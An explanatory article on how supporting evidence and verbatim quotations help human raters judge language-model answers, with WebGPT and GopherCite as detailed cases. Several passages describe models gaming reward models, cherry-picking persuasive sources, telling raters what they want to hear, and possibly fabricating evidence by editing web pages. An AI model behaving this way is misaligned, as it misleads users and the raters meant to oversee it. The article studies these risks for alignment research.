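# Supporting evidence and verified quotations as aids to human evaluators

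## Why raters need evidence, and what attaching it changes

Developers of language models pay people, called raters, to score or compare the models' outputs, and use these judgments both to measure the models and to train them. Many outputs contain factual claims that a rater cannot confirm from memory, so some developers have the model attach evidence to its answer. This evidence can be a source, a passage from the source, or a verbatim quotation, meaning a string of words that occurs exactly in the source. The rater can then read a short text and decide whether it supports the claim, instead of having to find out whether the claim is true. This saves labour, but results differ across studies on whether it also produces better judgments.

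### One claim, checked three ways

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, use as their main example the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A rater with no source has to look up Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date, make sure the release date is for the original and not a reissue, and subtract. If the model links to the Wikipedia article on Harrison, the rater doesn't have to search for a source but still has to find two dates that may be far apart on a long page. If the model instead quotes two sentences from the article, one giving Harrison's birth as 25 February 1943 and the other naming *Wonderwall Music* as his debut solo album, released in November 1968, the rater only has to read them and subtract. Harrison turned 25 in February 1968, so the claim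 follows. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, give this easier checking as their reason for having a model quote specific passages instead of linking to whole pages.

A patient rater would get the Harrison claim right in any of the three conditions, but other claims are harder. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowd workers checked sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models, using whatever they could find online. Individual ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, and majority votes among several raters matched it 80.6% of the time. The reference labels came from other, higher-quality human raters, so these percentages measure agreement with those raters rather than factual accuracy.

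Experts have this difficulty too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long AI-written research reports on questions the specialists had proposed. The researchers included hidden test claims whose correct labels they already knew, and the specialists' accuracy on these was 60.8%. Four in five of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so the score mostly reflects errors the specialists missed. The researchers then changed the task so that whenever a verification program disagreed with the current label, it had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. Evidence alone cannot explain the whole gain, since the specialists also saw the programs' verdicts, returned to the material several times, and worked with stronger programs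 in each round. Still, the result suggests that experts are better at judging a case presented to them than at building one themselves, which can take hours for a single claim of this kind.

### How a rating becomes a reward

A mistaken rating affects more than one entry in a table when ratings are used to train a model. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the usual training procedure, described below, to a version of the language model GPT-3 that could browse the web.

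1. Raters see two answers to the same question and say which is better, or call a tie.
2. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward *r*.
3. Developers use the reward to get higher-scoring answers, by reinforcement learning, by best-of-n selection, or by both.

The reward has a definite meaning. For two answers A and B, the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers A is

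P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the probability to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, with a tie counting as half a vote for each answer. Reinforcement learning then changes the answering model so that it tends to produce answers with higher rewards. A penalty for straying far from the starting model limits how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-n leaves the answering model unchanged. The system draws n answers, scores them and returns the one with the highest reward.

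This procedure rewards truth only to the extent that raters choose true answers. Suppose one answer correctly gives Harrison's age as 25, and another gives it as 24 but adds some confident detail about the recording sessions. Raters who cannot check the age may well prefer the fuller answer. Nothing in the data marks that preference as a mistake, so the reward model is trained to give higher rewards to confident detail, and the answering model learns to supply it, correct or not. Jain and colleagues describe the general danger of feedback that rewards behaviour which only looks good, and they list misleading information and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) among the results.

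Random rating errors move the estimated probabilities toward 50%, but with enough comparisons the better answer still ends up with the higher reward. Errors that raters share put the worse answer on top, and collecting more ratings of the same kind only reinforces the wrong order in the reward model. Selecting the highest-reward answer from many draws then makes users more likely to see the error. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a false claim so convincing that the reward model ranks that answer above every honest one. A user who receives a single draw gets such an answer 1% of the time. With best-of-64, such an answer wins if it appears at least once in the 64 draws, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

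Attached evidence also affects training. The reward model that Nakano and colleagues trained scores an answer together with its references, so the choice of references affects the reward as much as the wording does. Training therefore favours strong evidence if raters are good at telling it from weak evidence, but favours evidence that looks authoritative if that appearance sways them.

### Four questions about a quoted claim

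The proposal that answering systems should cite their sources grew out of research on web search. In *Rethinking Search*, Metzler, Tay and colleagues (2021) observed that a search engine returns documents and leaves the reader to work out the answer, while a language model returns an answer but cannot identify the documents behind it. When asked about the health benefits and risks of red wine, the language model of the time gave a fluent reply with no indication of how authoritative or complete it was. They envisioned a system that would give a similar reply but cite authoritative sources and make their provenance visible. They also noted that a system that writes first and looks for citations afterwards is simpler to build, but its text and citations may not fit together.

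Even a well-formed citation leaves four questions open: whether the quotation appears in the named source, whether it supports the claim, whether the source is reliable, and whether the claim is true. The answers vary independently. A genuine quotation that gives only Harrison's date of birth does not support any claim about his age at the album's release. If a fan page misprints his birth year as 1944, a genuine quotation from it could fully support the false claim that he was 24. A model could also invent a quotation to support the true claim that he was 25.

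The only thing software can settle by itself is whether a quotation exists in the source, which it does by comparing the quoted string with the source text. GopherCite, the system of Menick and colleagues, enforces the match in advance by restricting the model to exact strings from the retrieved documents while it is quoting. A match guarantees nothing else about the quotation. Jain and colleagues told their raters that the quoted text was certain to come from the web page, but warned them that it might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

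Rashkin and colleagues defined a standard for judging whether a source supports a sentence, which they called "attributable to identified sources". Let *s* be a sentence that a reader can understand on its own, given the time at which someone asserts it, and let *P* be the passages that the system supplies from a larger body of text. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to P, s". If the sentence comes from a conversation, the reader must first use the earlier turns to fill in what it leaves out. For "He was 25 years old", the reader fills in who he was and at what moment, then tests the completed sentence. A sentence that nobody can complete fails. Annotators first read the output without the source and say whether they understand it, because a reader with the source at hand tends to repair a vague sentence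 without noticing. They then see the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the output, answering no if even one detail has been altered.

The definition narrows what annotators must judge, but applying it still takes judgment. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a passage that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, paired with the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the passage supports the claim only for a reader who knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. The definition deliberately excludes the quality of the source and the truth of the claim so that other measures can cover them. The instructions count missing context as a failure of attribution, but an annotator can notice the omission only if the context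 appears in *P*. When *P* is two sentences long, the annotator cannot see what the rest of the page adds.

Other projects have defined support differently. Raters for WebGPT could count a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge, so their ratings also depended on the reliability of the source. Raters for GopherCite had to answer no if they happened to know that the claim was false, so their ratings also depended on truth. The percentages of "supported" answers from different projects are therefore not directly comparable. In what follows, a claim is supported if the attached evidence, once accepted, is enough to establish it, and true if it holds in the world, whatever the evidence.

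Software can help assess the reliability of sources. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked experts to sort the sources that AI systems cite in political answers into six types, including primary, scholarly, journalistic and informal. The experts agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A language model given the same task reached an average F1 score of 0.75 across the six types, measured against the experts' final labels (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found). It scored higher, 0.95, on whether a state controls the outlet, though the experts agreed less closely on that question. Both tasks concern the kind of source, and a source of a respectable kind can still be wrong on the matter at hand. The NewsBench scoring rule does not yet penalize sources cited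 on topics outside their expertise.

Truth is the hardest of the four to judge, and a supporting text does not settle it. Huang and colleagues object to the common practice of checking each claim against its cited source, because that source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked by the model. They propose searching the wider literature instead, which brings back the work that the citation was meant to save. Even then, the label depends on how unclear cases are treated. The NewsBench fact-checkers consulted outside sources and marked a claim false only where clear evidence contradicted it, so they labelled ambiguous and contested claims true.

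### Measuring whether evidence helps

Rater accuracy is the share of items on which the rater's verdict matches the reference label. It is the obvious measure of whether assistance works, but it can hide overreliance and underreliance on the assistant. Jain and colleagues therefore split the items by whether their assistant, a fact-checking model, had reached the right verdict. Overreliance means raters do worse with assistance than without it on items where the assistant is wrong. Underreliance means raters still answer wrongly on items where the assistant is right. The following counts are invented.

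| Correct verdicts by raters | Assistant right (70 claims) | Assistant wrong (30 claims) | All 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without assistance | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| With assistance | 63 | 12 | 75 |

Raters' overall accuracy rises from 70% to 75% with assistance, but this average hides two kinds of error. On the 70 claims where the assistant is right, raters still get 7 wrong, an underreliance of 10%. On the other 30, their correct verdicts drop from 20 to 12 because they follow the assistant's wrong answers, which is overreliance. The overall gain depends on how often the assistant is right. If its accuracy fell below about 59% and raters kept the same habits, they would do better without it.

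When a model attaches evidence to its own answer, it takes the place of the assistant, and the split is between its correct and incorrect claims. Jain and colleagues point out a weakness of this measure in their own experiment. A model can reach the wrong verdict and still show passages that lead a careful reader to the right one.

### The hope and the worry

Attaching evidence gives raters an easier task. Nakano and colleagues argue that it is very hard to evaluate whether an arbitrary claim is true, since claims can be technical, subjective or vague, but much easier to judge how well a given set of sources supports one. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for judging support, which should help raters agree and so make each comparison more useful for training. Their raters still took about ten minutes to compare two answers, even with references supplied and no independent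 research required.

The main objection, from the same paper, is that rewarding references for convincing raters encourages a model to cherry-pick them, even when the selection misrepresents the evidence as a whole. Nakano and colleagues add that citations make an answer look more authoritative, which could lead readers to rely on it too much.

If the hope is right, attached evidence gives verifiable support, and raters who see it accept more correct claims and reject more incorrect ones. If the worry is right, it gives persuasive support, and raters accept more claims of both kinds. Researchers cannot tell which is right by recording only how often people accept or prefer answers with citations, because acceptance can rise in either case. They need items whose truth they know independently, including enough false claims to see what raters do when the evidence is misleading.

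## Training with references: WebGPT

In 2021, OpenAI built a research prototype called WebGPT by training GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to look things up in a text-only web browser and answer with references. The post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* presents WebGPT as an early attempt at models that are useful for many tasks and rarely make careless false statements. Jacob Hilton of the WebGPT team spent the first half of 2022 on a chat version, which he handed to his colleague John Schulman. According to *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, an interview by the science writer Chris Patrick, the chat version eventually became ChatGPT.

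### Browsing and quoting

WebGPT worked in short cycles. At the start of each, the software gave the model a new plain-text summary containing the question, the passages quoted so far, the past actions, part of the current page and the number of actions left. The model replied with one command, and the software carried it out. The model had no other memory of what it had done.

| Command | Effect |
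|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and shows the results |
| Clicked on link | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where a given text occurs |
| Quote | Stores a given text as a reference, if it occurs on the current page |
| Scrolled down, Scrolled up | Moves through the page, up to three steps at a time |
| Top, Back | Returns to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
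| End: Answer | Stops browsing and moves on to writing the answer |
| End: Nonsense, End: Controversial | Stops browsing without writing an answer |

Any other output used up an action and had no other effect. Nakano and colleagues used Bing because it was already powerful and up to date. Training could then focus on how to use a search engine, which people do well and a model can imitate.

The WebGPT paper illustrates the browser with the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?" The first action is a search for how to train crows to bring gifts, and the second opens a result called "Gifts From Crows" on a birdwatching site. The third quotes the page's statement that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans as well as to their own species. The fourth returns to the search results, where another page offers advice on making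 friends with crows. After these four actions, 96 remain.

To quote a sentence, the model has to write it out. For a long passage, it can give the opening and closing words instead of the whole text. The software then looks for a match in the text of the page, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. If it finds one, it stores the extract with the page title and the site's domain name.

Browsing ends when the model issues an end command, runs out of actions, or reaches the maximum total length of references. If it has at least one reference, it then receives the question and the numbered references and writes its answer from them. It can no longer see text that it read but did not quote. In the crow example, the stored sentence would come back as reference 1. That sentence would support only a limited answer, because it states that crows give gifts but doesn't explain how to encourage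 them to. The model would have to use its remaining actions to find more practical information.

To guard against copying, the designers also removed Reddit and Quora from the search results and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or with the reference answer, if there was one.

### What a rater saw

Nakano and colleagues print an answer to a different, randomly picked question about why people decided that certain words were "bad" and unfit for social settings. The model had collected five references. Three are extracts from one Vermont Public Radio page, and the other two are from a University of Virginia news site and the language-learning company Babbel. The answer cites only two extracts, both from the radio page.

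A rater can check the answer quickly. The second extract says nearly the same thing as the answer's claim that each word has its own history and means different things in different cultures and families. The third extract supports the claim that "bad" words tend to concern things people avoid discussing in public, such as bathroom functions, but as the opinion of Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist whom the answer does not mention. A careful rater could notice that the answer presents one expert's view as a general statement. The references don't show whether other experts disagree with him, so a rater who wanted to know would have to do the research that the references were meant to make unnecessary.

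### Demonstrations, comparisons and the trustworthiness of sources

GPT-3 could not initially use the browser's commands, so the first step was to record people using the browser. Contractors produced about 6,000 demonstrations, in which they researched and answered a question, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. More than nine in ten questions in both sets came from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A demonstration took around 15 minutes and a comparison around 10, which adds up to about 1,500 hours for the demonstrations and 3,600 for the comparisons. The model therefore learned the preferences of a small and fairly educated group, since there were only 56 contractors, usually with at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them supplied about half of the data.

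For a comparison, the full procedure was as follows.

1. The rater reads the question, and can flag it as senseless or unsuitable.
2. The rater reads the first answer with its references and rates how trustworthy the references are, if the answer relies on them.
3. The rater marks each claim with its level of support and its relevance, then does the same for the second answer.
4. The rater compares the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
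5. The rater gives an overall verdict on which answer is more useful.

Raters were instructed to base their overall verdict mainly on whether an answer contained unsupported information, then on whether it answered the core question, and then on whether it offered other helpful information. Coherence and citation errors ranked below these, and irrelevant material usually came last.

To count as supported, a claim that was not common knowledge needed a *reliable* reference. The paper's appendix tells raters to judge trustworthiness but does not define reliability, and it leaves the detailed rules to a separate instruction document for the contractors. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge making difficult judgment calls on this point and do not expect everyone to agree with them. OpenAI's announcement of the system lists related questions the team had to settle, including which claims are obvious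 enough to need no source and how to weigh accuracy against coherence.

Raters' opinions of sources had only an indirect effect on the model. For most of the project, raters had to complete the steps before the overall verdict only 10% of the time, and the reward model learned from the overall verdict alone, with "better" and "much better" merged into one label. If a rater distrusted a source but still preferred the answer that used it, that answer counted simply as a win in the training data. The researchers also trained the reward model to predict some of the more detailed judgments, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. They concluded that WebGPT had not learned much of the nuance in their rules.

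### The four training methods

The team trained GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They first used behaviour cloning, which trains the model to issue the same commands as the human demonstrators. Starting from the cloned model, they then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

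Nakano and colleagues describe the reward as an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the expected preferences. By the formula given earlier, an answer with a one-point lead is expected to be preferred 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead about 88%.

The other two methods used this reward to get better answers. In reinforcement learning, the cloned model answered new questions and received the reward at the end of each session. After every session, the team had it write 15 more answers from the same references, which roughly doubled how much it learned from a given amount of data. They tried this because writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing for evidence did, despite taking far fewer steps.

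The last method was best-of-n, which the paper also calls rejection sampling. It used 4, 16 or 64 answers, each from its own browsing session. The largest model with 64 answers gave the best results, and the figures below are for that version.

### Results against people and against known answers

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, with ties counting as half. Both sets of answers included references, and the raters followed the same detailed procedure that had produced the training data. Imitation alone should not take a model past 50%, so Nakano and colleagues take the result as a sign that human feedback was essential. They allow that a model could also do better than the people it imitates by being more consistent. The raters judged WebGPT's answers to be about as factually accurate as the demonstrators'.

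The second test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit answers to the same questions, and raters preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. Reddit answers do not usually have citations, so for this test the team removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers. They also hired new raters who had not seen the detailed instructions and gave them short ones, which included using a search engine for any claim that was not obvious to them.

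The researchers trust the first test more, although its margin is smaller. Raters struggle to check facts without references, even with a search engine. WebGPT's answers also differed in style from Reddit posts, which could reveal where an answer came from. And people go to that forum for original, simplified explanations, which WebGPT's answers were not meant to be.

Both percentages measure raters' approval, and the first comes from the same kind of rater, following the same instructions, as those whose approval the system was built to win. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides a check that does not depend on the model's own references. It contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Humans answered 94% of them truthfully, and the best language model tested answered 58% truthfully.

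WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The distinction matters because an evasive reply counts as truthful. With one of the prompts, GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. WebGPT almost always attempted an answer, and all three sizes of WebGPT beat every GPT-3 model on both measures. The comparison is slightly uneven because people scored WebGPT's answers while an automatic metric scored GPT-3's. The team also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (word fragments), which left about 3% empty across the three sizes, and these also counted as truthful.

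Nakano and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short, known answers. They trained GPT-3 to extract a short answer from what the browsing model had written, which gave 69.5% accuracy, compared with 58.7% for GPT-3 alone. In this experiment the browsing model had only imitated demonstrators, without a reward model or best-of-n selection, so the gain came from looking things up.

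The TruthfulQA gain is harder to attribute to a single cause. WebGPT differed from GPT-3 in several ways, including web access, training on demonstrations and selection of answers by a reward model. The researchers credit the incentive to prefer reliable sources, which they trace partly to Bing's filtering and partly to their own instructions to contractors. They did not train a version whose raters saw no references, so the results cannot show how much the references contributed.

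### Why choosing among 64 answers beat reinforcement learning

Raters preferred the best-of-64 system's answers to those of the cloned model it was built on 68% of the time. When the same cloned model was trained with reinforcement learning, raters preferred the resulting model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. These rates correspond to reward differences of about 0.75 and 0.32. If the reward scale predicted preferences exactly, raters would choose a best-of-64 answer over one from the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time.

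Both methods optimize the same reward, and Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 uses far more computation for each question, and having many attempts may itself help. It also suits the web, where nobody can tell in advance which page will be useful. With up to 100 actions per session, the 64 sessions can take as many as 6,400 actions before the system compares what they found, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning and used once has to commit to a single route.

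Another possible reason is that the reward model had learned mainly from answers produced by cloned models and by best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning changes the answering model, which can then write answers unlike any that the raters compared. The reward model scores such answers less reliably, so training can raise the reward by exploiting scoring errors without improving the answers. Reinforcement learning also requires careful tuning, which best-of-n does not.

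Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone. The researchers suggest that both methods optimized for the same flawed reward model, and that reinforcement learning made the answers less varied, leaving best-of-64 less to choose from. They add that carefully tuning the cloned model had already closed much of the gap they first saw between it and the reinforcement learning model.

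WebGPT used a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, to check that best-of-n was not simply exploiting the first. The second model's scores for the selected answers predicted human preferences well when best-of-n chose from up to 64 answers. The researchers expected its scores to become too optimistic with many more answers, as selection began to exploit its mistakes too.

### Whether the references improved the ratings

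Nakano and colleagues expected references to make feedback more accurate and less noisy. They also list transparency as a benefit, since anyone can inspect the browsing session and users can follow up on the sources themselves.

The paper reports that raters agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. Two people choosing by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the raters agreed well above chance but still differed often. The paper argues plausibly that references improve ratings, but it gives no agreement figure for raters without references and reports no experiment in which people judged the same answers with and without them. The Reddit test removed the references, but it also changed the raters, the instructions and the competing answers, so the difference between 56% and 69% does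 not show what effect the references had.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that WebGPT's raters based their choices mainly on accuracy. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) analysed 50 written justifications from WebGPT's raters and 50 from subject experts who had judged long answers in a separate study. The experts mentioned factuality in 36 of their justifications, compared with 20 for WebGPT's raters. The experts mentioned completeness about twice as often, while WebGPT's raters were far more likely to base a preference on conciseness or specific detail.

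This is weak evidence about references. WebGPT's raters could leave the justification blank and often wrote very little, so they may have checked the facts without mentioning it. The two groups also judged different answers. Still, the evidence suggests that a rater can have the references and choose an answer for other reasons.

### The designers' own warnings

OpenAI expected cherry-picking to get worse as models improved. It wrote in its WebGPT announcement that citing sources would eventually not be enough, because a sufficiently capable model would choose sources for their persuasive effect. The team hoped to counter this with debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim.

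The WebGPT researchers saw an early sign of the problem in the model's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. To test this, they wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each of ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions. For the moon landing, they asked whether it could really be fake, when it happened, and why the government faked it. They counted an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims. Affirming questions tended to draw inaccurate answers more often, although the researchers considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion. Answers from all three models, especially the larger ones, rejected the false belief more often than they endorsed it, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on this. The experiment therefore only partly supports the paper's broader claim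 that WebGPT usually accepts a question's assumptions.

An answer can also make an assumption that the question does not. The researchers collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" Twenty of them contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The answer with the highest reward, which best-of-64 would have returned, said that there is no standard *American* wedding. References would not necessarily help a rater notice the assumption, since a page about American weddings can support every sentence.

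Some of WebGPT's sources were unreliable. When asked whether someone who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect that such failures occur because the training questions differed from those in TruthfulQA. Raters had mostly seen ordinary questions from curious people, so the model got little practice with questions that attract unreliable pages. The researchers suggest training on questions chosen to provoke this failure and paying close attention to how raters judge the trustworthiness of sources.

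WebGPT also made mistakes when its sources were sound, usually while paraphrasing or combining them. The researchers believed it made up less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot. The researchers don't specify whether raters struggled mainly with GPT-3's answers, which came without references, or with WebGPT's as well. If they also struggled with WebGPT's, having the source text at hand was not enough for them to catch small distortions of it.

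The team worried that citations would lead readers to rely on WebGPT too much, particularly on unfamiliar questions, where the model could make more mistakes than humans.

Live access to the web raised a more distant concern, that a model might manufacture its own evidence. A model able to fill in web forms could edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it. If it once did this by chance and raters approved of the answer, reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the behaviour, even if no human had demonstrated it. Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, since it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. But they argued that developers of more capable models should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving those models access to the web, even during training.

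## Training with verbatim quotations: GopherCite

In March 2022, a few months after WebGPT appeared, Alphabet's AI laboratory DeepMind announced GopherCite, a system that backs each answer with one verbatim quotation from a web page. It is a further-trained version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. WebGPT chose its own searches and collected short extracts as it browsed, but GopherCite doesn't browse. The software passes the user's question to Google Search unchanged, and the model reads a long stretch of one of the resulting pages and picks a passage to quote.

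*GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's announcement of the system, compares it with plain Gopher on the question of how many times Lake Placid has hosted the Winter Olympics. Gopher gave three years, 1932, 1936 and 1980, but 1936 was made up. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage that lists 1932 and 1980. Nothing in Gopher's answer would lead a reader to doubt 1936 in particular, but a reader can check GopherCite's answer by counting the years in the quotation.

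### The answer first, the evidence second

GopherCite writes its answer, the title of the source page and the quotation as one string, with markers between the parts so that software can separate them. In one example, the answer is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that lists the cartoon's characters and calls Scooby-Doo a talking Great Dane. A language model writes from left to right, so Menick and colleagues express the probability of the whole string as

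P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c),

where c is the text of the retrieved documents. Probability theory would allow the same split with the evidence first. The designers chose to put the answer first, so the model settles on an answer and then looks for a quotation to go with it.

This order lets the system calculate how likely an answer is without considering the evidence, and it lets a developer give the model a finished claim and have it add a quotation. But the probabilities of all possible quotations add up to one whatever the answer is, so the model has to quote something even if the documents contain no support. When asked for the day the pubs ran dry in a poem called "9-3", GopherCite answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lyrics that describe the pubs running dry but contain no date. Raters marked the answer as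 unsupported.

In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), the interviewer Daniel Filan raised a concern with Irving, one of GopherCite's designers, that the training objective amounted to inventing convincing evidence for an answer already given. Irving replied that the model reads the document before it answers, so people at least know which document it had access to. He thought that finding out where in the model an answer really comes from was a job for interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Menick and colleagues likewise do not claim that the quotation is the model's reason for its answer.

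A quotation found after the answer is written can still establish a claim, which is enough for a rater who only wants to know whether the claim is true. The more serious problem is that the model looks only for text that supports its answer, and the format has no place for text that counts against it.

### From the question to the displayed answer

When a user asks a question, the system works as follows.

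1. The software sends the question to Google and collects up to ten pages.
2. It cuts long pages down to a stretch around the snippet that Google displayed in its results.
3. The model writes a number of answers with quotations, 64 in some of the main tests. It takes the pages in turn and reads only one page for each answer.
4. The reward model scores every answer together with its quotation.
5. The system displays the pair with the highest score.

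This is best-of-n selection again. With eight pages and 64 samples, the model makes eight attempts per page. Each attempt uses only one page, so the model cannot detect when another page contradicts the one it is quoting. The reward model doesn't compare pages either, because it scores each answer-quotation pair separately.

The model writes its answer before the supporting quotation, but selection also lets the text available for quoting affect which answer the user sees. An answer with a weak quotation is less likely to be selected than one with a strong quotation. This usually helps, since invented facts are harder to back up than real ones.

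The team used Gopher to produce the first demonstrations, whereas OpenAI had paid people to write them for WebGPT. They showed Gopher a few examples in its prompt, had it generate tens of thousands of candidate answers, and asked contractors to pick out the good ones. About 5,000 good answers were enough to teach the model the format. The team then trained a reward model on raters' comparisons and used it both for selecting answers and for reinforcement learning. They ran the cycle of rating and training four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions from ELI5, the Reddit-based set that also supplied most of WebGPT's questions.

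### What raters judged, and who they were

Raters saw a question and two candidate answers. Each answer appeared in a blue box, next to a grey box with the page title and the quotation. The raters answered up to three questions about what they saw.

| Judgment | What raters had to decide |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Whether the answer would be a reasonable reply to the question in a conversation |
| Supported | Whether the evidence is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true |
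| Preferred | Which of the two answers is better, with ties allowed |

Raters need to judge both plausibility and support, because an answer can have one without the other. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted the same statement from a page of strawberry trivia. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, because the answer doesn't explain anything. Asked about a town in West Yorkshire, on the River Aire, with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford", which fits, but its quotation mentioned only the rugby team. Raters marked this answer as plausible but unsupported.

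Raters had to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that was not. If both answers or neither met this standard, they could choose the more helpful or more fluent one, or the one with less to read, for instance because its evidence was shorter. They also had to explain each choice in at least seven words. The instructions described the answers as the work of an untrustworthy model and told raters not to search the web. The interface left out the page's address, and the printed version of the instructions, written for quotations from Wikipedia, told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The task therefore required almost no judgment of the source's reliability.

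The researchers recruited raters in the United Kingdom who spoke English as their first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round of screening, 100 of them judged 20 comparisons that the researchers had already judged. To pass, a rater had to agree with the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of the three judgments, excluding ties, and 24 passed. After three more rounds, the team had 113 "super raters", who supplied all the human ratings used for training.

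Such screening removes raters who are careless or misread the instructions. It does not correct the researchers' own mistakes, because a rater who sees a problem the researchers missed gets a lower agreement score.

The team trained the reward model on 33,242 comparisons. According to the paper's appendix, they built 5,817 of these from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had already checked against Wikipedia, rather than from raters' comparisons of GopherCite's answers. Some of the FEVER pairs compared a claim with its negation, with the same quotation attached to both. Others contained two copies of the same answer, one with a real quotation and the other with random sentences, which trained the reward model directly to distinguish evidence from filler. The researchers judged 50 of the constructed pairs themselves and agreed with the automatic label on 87%.

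### Why the reward model could not notice missing context

The reward model received the question, the answer, the title and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues wanted it to work from the same material as the raters. Its score is thus a function

r(question, answer, title, quotation),

and it gives equal scores whenever these four inputs are the same. Suppose that two pages with the same title contain the same passage, and that one of them retracts it in the next sentence. The reward model has no means of telling the two cases apart. More ratings wouldn't help, because the raters could not tell them apart either. Giving the full page to the reward model alone would not help much, since it would still be learning to predict the verdicts of people who had not seen the page.

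GopherCite gave one of its better answers when asked whether microwave ovens destroy nutrients, replying that microwaving might actually help to retain them. The supporting quotation compares microwaving with boiling and ends with a caveat that nobody is likely ever to know all of microwaving's effects, because chemists have not identified every compound in food. If the model had ended the quotation one sentence earlier, raters would have seen a stronger case and had less to read, which they were instructed to treat as an advantage. Training on such ratings does not reward the model for including the caveat.

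One remedy is to show raters more of the page, but this uses up the time that the quotation was meant to save. When Filan asked about this trade-off, Irving suggested that better procedures could also improve ratings without taking longer. For example, the model could point out the instruction that matters most in each case.

### Ratings on ordinary questions

The researchers tested GopherCite on two small sets of questions. The first had 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people typed into Google. None of the 115 overlapped with the training data, and all had ratings for every system. The second set had 121 questions from ELI5, which call for explanations. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters marked as both plausible and supported.

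| Answer and evidence | Natural Questions (115) | ELI5 (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Human answer with the paragraph a human chose | 83.5 ± 5.7 | – |
| Human answer with a random sentence from the article | 3.5 ± 2.8 | – |
| Human answer with the article's first sentence | 19.1 ± 6.0 | – |
| Human answer with the sentence that best matches in wording | 51.3 ± 7.7 | – |
| FiD-DPR, a leading question-answering model of the time | 58.3 ± 7.6 | – |
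| Gopher, prompted to write its own quotation | – | 20.7 ± 6.1 |
| Gopher, with evidence chosen by word overlap | – | 42.1 ± 7.4 |
| GopherCite before reinforcement learning, one draw | 50.4 ± 7.7 | 36.4 ± 7.2 |
| GopherCite after reinforcement learning, one draw | 60.9 ± 7.5 | 46.3 ± 7.5 |
| GopherCite before reinforcement learning, best of 64 | 80.0 ± 6.1 | 57.9 ± 7.4 |
| GopherCite after reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8 ± 6.7 | 66.9 ± 7.0 |

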